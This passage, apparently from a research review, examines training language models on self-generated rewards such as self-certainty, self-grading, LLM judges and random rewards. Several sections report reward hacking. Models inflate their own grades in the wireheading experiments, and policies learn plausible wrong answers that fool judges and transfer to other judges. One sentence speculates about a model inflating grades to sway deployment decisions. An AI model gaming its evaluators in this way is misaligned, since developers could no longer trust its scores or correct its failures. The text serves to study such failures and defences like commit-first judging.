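Later studies found that the weighted form collapses too. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the same MATH problems, with self-certainty and two other certainty rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting level. Only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. In some runs, the responses suddenly became very short and training broke down.

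In contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw no such decline when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor for 58 steps. Both groups used 128 problems per update and seven or eight responses per problem. They used different training software and may have used different prompts, but neither study shows why their results differed.

Rahman and colleagues ran 496 updates and found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested, across Qwen and Llama models. This included Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had improved when they rewarded majority votes. The exception that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore have been a delayed collapse.

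The most recent evidence comes from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, in which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on three models, again with MATH. All three improved early and then got worse. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, validation accuracy fell to zero while self-certainty rose. Zhao and colleagues had reported that the same Llama model improved steadily when trained on the same dataset, with its MATH score rising from 43.6 to 47.6 percent.

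A trainer who stops in time can keep some of the gains. For each baseline, Lu and colleagues kept the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy and tested it on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. These are the average scores in percent:

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
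| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 43.8 |

The two Qwen models got most of the benefit of gold labels, but the Llama model got almost none. Choosing when to stop training also required a validation set with known answers, which a developer without labels wouldn't have.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the tokens that cause the decline. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate versions of the model, each rewarded for the average self-certainty of one band of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens produced fast gains and then a large decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement, and validation accuracy ended at about 60 percent.

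Self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can raise its average self-certainty just by becoming more certain of tokens that were never in doubt, which fits this result. In Intuitor runs on all three models, self-certainty also became more uneven within responses than at the start.

### Words that mark hesitation

Zhang and colleagues connect the decline to certain words becoming rarer during training. In a chain of reasoning, "but" and "wait" often mark the point where a model contradicts its earlier analysis, and "since" and "because" introduce a more detailed argument. The model's next-token distribution tends to have high entropy at these words, and all three of the team's certainty rewards push entropy down.

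They suggest that a base model starts out underconfident and benefits from losing some entropy, until it becomes overconfident and stops re-examining its work. The data fit this account, but they don't show that losing the words caused the loss of accuracy, since the fall in entropy could have caused both.

Zhang and colleagues also use entropy to explain why instruction-tuned models gained little. These models start with lower entropy than base models from the same family. To test the idea, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, and trained the blends on self-certainty. The blends presumably also differ in how well they follow instructions. If the early gains are mostly better instruction-following, an instruction-tuned model has less to gain regardless of its entropy.

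### Certainty rewards for programming

Jin and colleagues ran the most detailed study of these failures. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, on 6,753 competitive programming problems. Four runs used certainty rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability, and probability disparity (the average gap in probability between the top two tokens at each position). A fifth run rewarded programs that passed tests.

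| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Index of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench did not drop at first. The token-entropy run peaked at 16.6 percent at step 30, above the 15.4 percent that the run with tests reached by step 100. The self-certainty run did worst, falling to 9.3 percent by step 200.

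The 8,192-token limit on responses may partly explain the early peaks. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens, so the model must often have hit the limit, and shorter reasoning would let it finish more programs. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit for evaluation, the run with tests scored 17.9 percent at step 80 and the best certainty run scored 14.7 percent.

The responses may have shrunk because the model learned to leave out the tokens it was least sure of. All four rewards average over tokens, so length alone doesn't change them, but leaving out low-confidence tokens raises the average. Suppose a response has 80 routine tokens with a log-probability of −0.05 each and 20 tokens of deliberation at −1 each. Its average is −0.24. Without the deliberation, the average rises to −0.05 and the response is a fifth shorter. This model's long responses contained a lot of hesitation that could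 be cut. Jin and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, though the loss of reasoning words supports it.

Padding raises the same average, and three of the four runs eventually padded their responses. By steps 150 to 170, the runs on token entropy, average log-probability and probability disparity were producing about 8,000 tokens per response, close to the limit, and their entropy had fallen almost to zero. Their accuracy was between 13.3 and 13.9 percent. Responses in the self-certainty run stayed short, at around 600 tokens.

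With 8 or 12 rollouts per problem instead of 16, responses were short by the end of training under those three rewards too. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the gradient signal. The smaller runs may instead have stopped too early to reach the padding stage. The self-certainty runs with 12 and 8 rollouts lasted only 70 and 80 steps, and the others may have been similarly short.

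Jin and colleagues also tested whether certainty still separates correct programs from incorrect ones after training. At step 105, they sampled eight programs per problem and computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if every correct program scores above every incorrect one and 0 if neither kind tends to score higher. On all four measures of certainty, the correlation was stronger in the model trained with tests than in the one trained on certainty. Certainty training had raised the scores of correct and incorrect programs alike, so their scores overlapped more.

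Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained with Intuitor than in the one trained on gold labels. The two results are compatible if certainty is informative early on and training then makes it less so, since Jin and colleagues measured a model whose responses had already shrunk.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct failed in much the same way as the 1.5B model. With a 16,000-token limit in training, the 1.5B model scored 15.2 percent on LiveCodeBench after training on random rewards, and at most 14.5 percent after training on certainty. However, random rewards badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

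Qwen3-4B was a clear exception. It scored 41.5 percent on one version of LiveCodeBench when trained on self-certainty, compared with 34.6 percent when trained with tests, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two methods scored about the same, at 26.3 and 26.5 percent. Jin and colleagues credit the model's greater capacity, but that doesn't explain why the larger 7B model failed. Many other runs looked healthy for at least as long before they collapsed.

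Even if certainty training can't continue for long, it might serve as a first stage before RLVR and save some of the work of writing and running tests. Jin and colleagues took the model at several points in the self-certainty run and trained it with tests for 40 more steps. The model reached 15.1 percent when started from step 50, about the same as when it was trained with tests from the beginning. It reached 12.5 percent from step 80 and 12.0 percent from step 105.

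They write that models from late in certainty training can't recover, but their appendix shows that this depends on the reward. After 105 steps on token entropy, the model still rose to 14.8 percent with tests, and after 105 steps on probability disparity, it reached 14.2 percent. The model trained on average log-probability briefly reached 13.9 percent, then fell to 12.9 percent.

Zhao and colleagues got a more favourable result in mathematics. Training with one pass through MATH using Intuitor and then one using gold labels gave 67.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 64.4 percent for two passes using gold labels. The difference is only 14 of the 500 problems, so it could be due to chance.

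## Controlled experiments on models that grade themselves

When a model's reward is its own grade, the reward can rise even if the answers don't improve. The model may give the same work higher grades, or it may learn to write wrong answers that the judge marks as correct. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, so experimenters have had to tell them apart by changing one part of the setup at a time.

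### Early work on self-grading

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta had a model judge responses and then trained it to prefer the ones it judged better. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) credits that work with significant gains on benchmarks.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that self-assigned scores can become inflated without any training. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author. The judge commented on a college application essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author used the comments to rewrite it. The experiment started with 23 essays and put each through five rewrites. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers who used the same rubric, and the human scores fell on the last rewrite. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and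 punctuation part of the rubric.

Seeing the earlier drafts and comments seems to have inflated the judge's scores. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also clear only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the model to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later drafts also rose.

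### Changing only what the reward depends on

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests whether a model inflates its grades because they determine its reward. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

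The last two conditions use the same prompt. The model answers and then writes a grade between 0 and 1, and the trainer updates the probabilities of both. In the Honest condition the reward doesn't depend on the grade, so the updates don't push the grade up or down on average. Any extra inflation in the Selfgrade condition must therefore come from the link between grade and reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing simple arithmetic such as adding and subtracting single-digit numbers, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds on 100 examples per task. It used REINFORCE, with a running average of past rewards instead of GRPO's group average.

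On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its external score ended near 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. On summarisation, grade inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade.

The external score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that fairly grades its summary at 0.8 might still get a ROUGE score of 0.3. The Honest model's gap of 0.55 between its own grade and its ROUGE score is therefore a poor measure of overconfidence. Comparing it with the Selfgrade model's gap of 0.92 is more informative, because the mismatch between the two scales affects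 both models. Only part of the 0.37 difference comes from higher grades. If the Honest model's summaries scored about 0.20, like those of the control, its average grade was about 0.75, and the Selfgrade model's was about 0.97. Higher grades would then explain about 0.22 of the difference, and worse summaries the other 0.15.

Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive because honest work earns less reward on them. But easy tasks also leave less room for inflation. A model that classifies 80 percent of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20, even if it gives itself a 1 every time.

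Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat solving the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that once every grade is close to 1, all rewards are nearly equal and the updates shrink to almost nothing, so a model that could already do single-digit arithmetic may keep that ability. Mistral's result is consistent with the dominance lemma, which predicts higher grades but does not cover accuracy.

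The experiment is good evidence that small models learn to inflate a grade when that grade is their reward. It covers two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which can cheat just by writing a larger number. Africa and Ting warn that a model that is more aware of its situation might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it, but their experiment doesn't test this.

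### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

When a separate copy of the model does the grading, the model can no longer raise its reward by writing a larger number. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies what training does in this case.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge received the question, the final answer and a written trace of the reasoning, but no reference answer. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. The trainer then paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The experiment used the reference answers only to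 measure accuracy.

On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average over three runs. Accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

To see where the rise came from, let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and $f$ its false-positive rate. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so the acceptance rate $p$ is

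$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

For the starting model, $a = 0.209$, $t = 0.964$ and $f = 0.651$, which gives an acceptance rate of $0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$. The judge already accepted nearly every correct answer, so the acceptance rate could rise much only if the policy answered more questions correctly or the judge accepted more wrong answers. The false-positive rate rose to 0.906 in the run with the smallest effect.

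Zhou calls the difference between acceptance and accuracy the judge–truth gap. Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a,$$

because $f$ can't exceed 1 and the last term on the left of the inequality only reduces the gap. A policy that is right 20 percent of the time can have a gap of up to 0.80, while one that is right 90 percent of the time can have a gap of at most 0.10. The observed gap of 0.735 was close to the limit of 0.791 set by the starting accuracy.

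This bound is true by arithmetic when $a$ is the current accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than all the answers, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. It is testable only if $a$ is the starting accuracy, and it then mainly predicts that training won't make the policy less accurate.

To check whether the judge had become more lenient during training, as it had in Africa and Ting's experiment, Zhou used the starting model as a frozen judge on a subset of 128 problems. The frozen judge's false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves must have become more convincing. In the same test, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for a 14B model. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average, and were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a fresh copy of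 the model had stayed close to human judgment, but the model doing the writing had not been trained on that copy's approval.

A control run kept the data and algorithm the same but rewarded exact matches with the gold label. The judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the corresponding run rewarded by the judge's verdicts, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This is strong evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation. It is weaker evidence about lost accuracy, because even gold labels raised accuracy only slightly in such short training.

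The effect doesn't appear in every run. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 0.24 in all five. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect than Qwen. It was also a stricter judge from the start, accepting only 13 percent of its own wrong answers.

### What happens when the policy may reason

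The main result depends heavily on how Zhou had the policy answer. Zhou switched off its reasoning mode and prompted it for only a short structured record with a final answer and a trace. The same 4B model solves 93 percent of these problems when it works them out as a judge. Its 20 percent accuracy as a policy therefore comes from the experimental setup, in which Zhou deliberately suppressed reasoning to create many wrong answers without changing the task.

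When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. The table compares four settings. The short answers are to GSM8K problems, and the long reasoning is on GSM-Plus, a set of variations on those problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Observed gap | Wrong answers accepted after training |
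|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, long reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The gap with long reasoning is small mostly because the model gave few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of them. If accuracy stayed near its starting value, about 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with nearly 80 percent with short answers. The long-reasoning row comes from a single run.

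Two other experiments suggest that a large gap doesn't require suppressed reasoning. In the first, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason at length about programming problems from LiveCodeBench, without any training. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhou used the model's own verdicts to select one. The gap was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Selecting the program that the judge rates highest optimizes for the judge's verdict, much as training does.

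In the second experiment, from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the policies wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems. One policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged by a frozen instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. Over 150 steps of GRPO, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 0.78 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy, 0.56, was almost the largest possible at that accuracy. With gold labels as the reward, the same recipe raised this policy's accuracy by about 0.05.

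Wang's judge had to answer yes or no in a single token, without reasoning first, which probably made it easier to fool. One accepted solution, written for a larger judge from the same family, correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

### Errors that convince other judges

If a policy had found a quirk of one judge, other judges should reject its answers. Zhou tested this by having five models judge the wrong answers that the 4B policy gave before training and after one round of it. The figures come from the run with the smallest effect.

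| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

All five judges accepted more wrong answers after training, although training used only the first. The rise was much smaller for Llama than for the Qwen models. Gemma's high figure mostly reflects its leniency at the start, but leniency doesn't explain everything. On 255 questions, three judges, one from each model family, unanimously accepted the policy's answer after training but not before. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

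Requiring all three families to agree helped less than one might hope. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers after training. To explain this, Zhou assumes that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. Judge $i$'s own false-positive rate, $f_i$, is the average of $q_i(s)$ over the wrong answers. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges have nothing else in common, then the share of wrong answers that all three accept is

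$$f_{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big] \;\ge\; f_1 f_2 f_3.$$

Suppose two judges each accept 90 percent of the plausible wrong answers and 10 percent of the others, and half the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 0.5. If their mistakes were independent overall, they would jointly accept 0.25 of the wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent only within each group, they jointly accept $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. Training raises this share by making more of the wrong answers plausible. In the run shown in the table, the judges jointly accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, compared with the 47 percent expected from independent judges.

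When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, true accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong answers that all three panel members accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The false-positive rate of a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 0.56 to 0.85.

It is less clear how general this transfer is. Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, and it accepted them only slightly more often than ordinary wrong answers. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred in part. A policy may be able to fool a weak judge with errors that would not fool other models.

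### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou instructed the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9 percent of the policy's wrong answers. The judge could see the candidate answer while it was supposed to be solving the problem independently.

The method that worked is now known as commit-first judging. The judge can see the candidate answer throughout, but it must write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and it accepts the candidate only if they match. On the subset of 128 problems, this reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2 percent, and the judge's own answer was correct 97 percent of the time. On the full test set, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidates did about equally well, with a false-positive rate of 1.0 to 1.2 percent, and accepted 97 percent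 of the correct answers.

Commit-first judging works because a convincing argument no longer helps a wrong answer. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake itself. Let $s$ now be the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Then

$$f \le 1 - s.$$

Zhou puts $1-s$, the upper bound on this judge's false-positive rate if it solves problems independently, at 0.07. The expected rate is below that bound because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. The judge that was told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 0.719, about ten times the bound, so it can't have been recomputing independently.

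In the Gemma experiments, some of the improvement from solving the problems before judging could come from giving the judge more room to reason. The ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problems first was Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on and a budget of 2,048 tokens. A test on identical text rules out a difference in the answers being judged. Qwen3-4B accepted 62 to 64 percent of the wrong answers from two of the inflated Gemma runs when it scored them directly, and about 1 percent or less when it first solved the problems without seeing the answers.

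Zhou also used the blind-solving verdict as the reward for training Qwen3-4B. This reward was much harder to fool. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

These tests give the judge a large advantage, since it could solve 93 percent of the problems while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved 20 percent. In practice, a self-judge would often have the same abilities as the policy, and commit-first judging would then come close to an agreement reward. In the earlier problem, the policy answers 12 half the time and the correct answer, 15, a quarter of the time. A copy that commits first will also answer 12 half the time, so it accepts 12 twice as often as it accepts 15. Training on its judgments would reinforce 12, just as a majority vote does.

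The programming experiment shows the same dependence on ability. When the judge first had to commit to its own solution, the gap after choosing among 16 programs fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found that even a strong judge can fail in this way. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 versions of a small Python function over 12 rounds, with the two best from each round as the starting point for the next. Half of each version's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the function really worked. Gozel counted the versions that scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests, in two runs per task:

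| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge had found the faulty line and praised it as a correct reading of the instructions. On the second, the commit-first judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed text and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one of the two runs, the final versions had exactly the same pass rate as the judge's solution.

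A quick test gives some warning of this. Gozel asked the judge to solve each task three times and ran the hidden checks on its solutions. It never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once, so the perfect result on the interval task may have depended on the judge committing to one of its better attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 versions. The test needs hidden checks, which a developer with no external source of truth won't have.

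### When checking is easier than solving

Self-judging has gone much better on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 2, 3 and 7 with $7 \times 3 - 2$. Checking an expression takes a single calculation, though finding one that works can take many attempts.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles for roughly 500 to 600 steps. The model wrote an expression, then judged whether it was correct when given a second prompt. Both models ended with higher accuracy on 1,000 held-out puzzles than they did with a certainty reward. Reward accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the judge. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the policy's true success rate kept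 rising.

He and colleagues most likely used the model's own verdict as the reward, and a ground-truth scoring function for the ground-truth condition and the measurements, but their description is ambiguous. They write that they used the scoring function for "reward score computation", which taken literally would mean the model never trained on its own verdict. That is unlikely, because training on the ground-truth reward is a separate condition in the same comparison, and in a related test they describe the self-verification reward as the proxy used during training. Reward accuracy would also have been 1 throughout if the scoring function had set the rewards.

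A judge that accepts every answer has a reward accuracy equal to the policy's own accuracy, so reward accuracy can recover just because the policy improves. A value just above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The rise in held-out accuracy is better evidence that the training worked.

A policy can learn from a poor judge as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi showed that, when the judge's errors are random, the average push towards correct answers is proportional to the difference between the two acceptance rates. In Zhou's main experiment, this difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so almost no useful signal remained. The difference presumably stayed large enough for learning on Countdown, because an expression either equals the target or doesn't, which leaves little room for a persuasive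 argument to mislead the judge.

Even on Countdown, success depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. In 2025, Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of puzzle, with a frozen copy as the judge and four different prompts. The policy learned to exploit three of them, and the judge began to accept many wrong expressions. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training closely tracked a run that used a formal verifier, and both gained about 20 percent over the starting model. Although the verifier set no rewards in the self-judged runs, Simonds and colleagues needed it to count the judge's false positives, which they refined the prompts to reduce.

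He and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60 percent accuracy to over 80 percent. The prompt that worked for both models tells the judge not to look for its own solution, which is the opposite of commit-first judging. This makes sense for this puzzle because many different expressions can reach the same target, so a correct expression needn't match the one the judge would have found.

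He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward and argue that such rewards don't get less reliable as the policy improves. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but it isn't guaranteed for a language model asked to do the same, as the three failed prompts of Simonds and colleagues show.

Integration problems are an intermediate case, since checking an integral takes more work than checking a sum. On a set of simple integrals, Simonds and colleagues' frozen 7B judge had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 10 percent. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the policy kept improving on the test problems. In a harder experiment, where the model also generated its own practice problems, it reached 43 percent on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, 8 percentage points above the starting model, and then levelled off. Simonds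 and colleagues attribute the plateau to the judge, which stayed the same while the policy improved.

Training can also improve the judge if something outside the model rewards accurate verdicts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), the policy judges its own work and earns a reward when its verdict matches that of a strong external judge or a rule-based verifier, so it loses reward when it grades a wrong answer generously. In safety experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter model agreed with the external judge on about 89 percent of its own outputs after about 100 training steps. In mathematics, weighting a majority vote by the model's verdicts raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points over a plain vote.

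## Measurements of why wrong labels can still improve a model

Many self-generated rewards are wrong, yet training on them usually improves a model for a while. Some of that improvement could be better reasoning, and some could come from changes that need no correct label, such as writing answers in the expected format or recalling a memorised solution. Several groups have tried to tell these causes apart by training on rewards they knew to be wrong, and one has compared the parameter updates directly.

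### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. Its greedy answer, built from its most probable tokens, changed between right and wrong on only three problems. The result depended on which of the eight rollouts earned the highest reward. The most confident rollout was usually correct during training on the two problems where the greedy answer became right, but it kept alternating between correct and incorrect on the one where the greedy answer became wrong.

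Training on one problem can also change the answers to others. He et al. chose six problems on which the most confident rollout was usually wrong. They trained the model on each separately and tested it on two problems outside the training data. The model got both test problems wrong at first and right by the end, although the training had mostly reinforced wrong answers.

This is less surprising given the choice of test problems. They were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model's most confident responses to them already tended to be correct. Any training that made the model more decisive might have fixed them. The experiment is good evidence that training on one problem affects performance on others, but two favourable cases can't show how often that effect is helpful.

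A third experiment used majority votes. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in the DAPO set and picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer won with more than 40 percent of the votes. They then trained on those 32, taking a new majority vote among eight rollouts at each step. One or two of the majority answers were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

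He and colleagues argue that a small training set changes the model only locally. In an ordinary run on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. A local change may explain why the model didn't get worse, but not why it improved.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a model improves when trained on labels that are almost all wrong, something other than the labels may be causing the improvement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a series of increasingly uninformative rewards. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training.

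| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the gold label | +29.1 |
| Matching a majority vote taken before training | +27.1 |
| Matching a wrong majority answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

For the third row, the researchers took a majority vote on every training problem and kept only the problems where the vote was wrong. The model earned a reward only by giving that wrong answer, yet it improved more than four-fifths as much as it did with gold labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. They also suggest that matching any label requires a readable final answer, which gives the model practice in completing solutions.

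The gain from the coin-flip reward is harder to explain, because that reward carries no information about the response. Much of the gain seems to come from more frequent use of Python code, which the model already wrote in 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses before training. It could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Responses with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for responses without it. Training on any of the rewards made code more common, and with random rewards the share of responses containing code eventually reached 95.6 percent.

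Shao and colleagues then induced the habit without training by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 28.6 points. Code explains only part of the improvement, however. The gain from wrong labels on MATH-500 persisted when the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing Python, although the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared.

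Most of these gains were specific to Qwen models. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only with gold labels, and random or wrong rewards either did not improve the Llama models or made them worse. The researchers also ran TTRL, Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method, on ten models, and it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others.

### How a coin flip can change a model

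Shao and colleagues traced the improvement from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can increase the training objective by changing a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates would be expected to cancel, because random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero.

The limit applies to the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the trainer sampled the rollouts. If the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.2, then once the ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the probability up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, the reverse holds. Random rewards therefore push the ratio back toward the permitted range, on average, whenever it leaves.

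That push depends on the token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never happens. The upward push still happens if the probability falls below 0.68. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so both pushes can happen. Over many updates, clipping therefore favours tokens that were already very likely.

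When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model in 650 steps. Some unclipped runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and add that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any real improvement in ability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this. They derive a bound on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything directly. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which may or may not help. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-Math can't be the only cause. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't consistently help and attributed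 the reported gains partly to how researchers evaluate the models. The mechanism is unsettled, but none of these explanations requires the reward to identify correct answers.

### Memorised test problems

The Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave several models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

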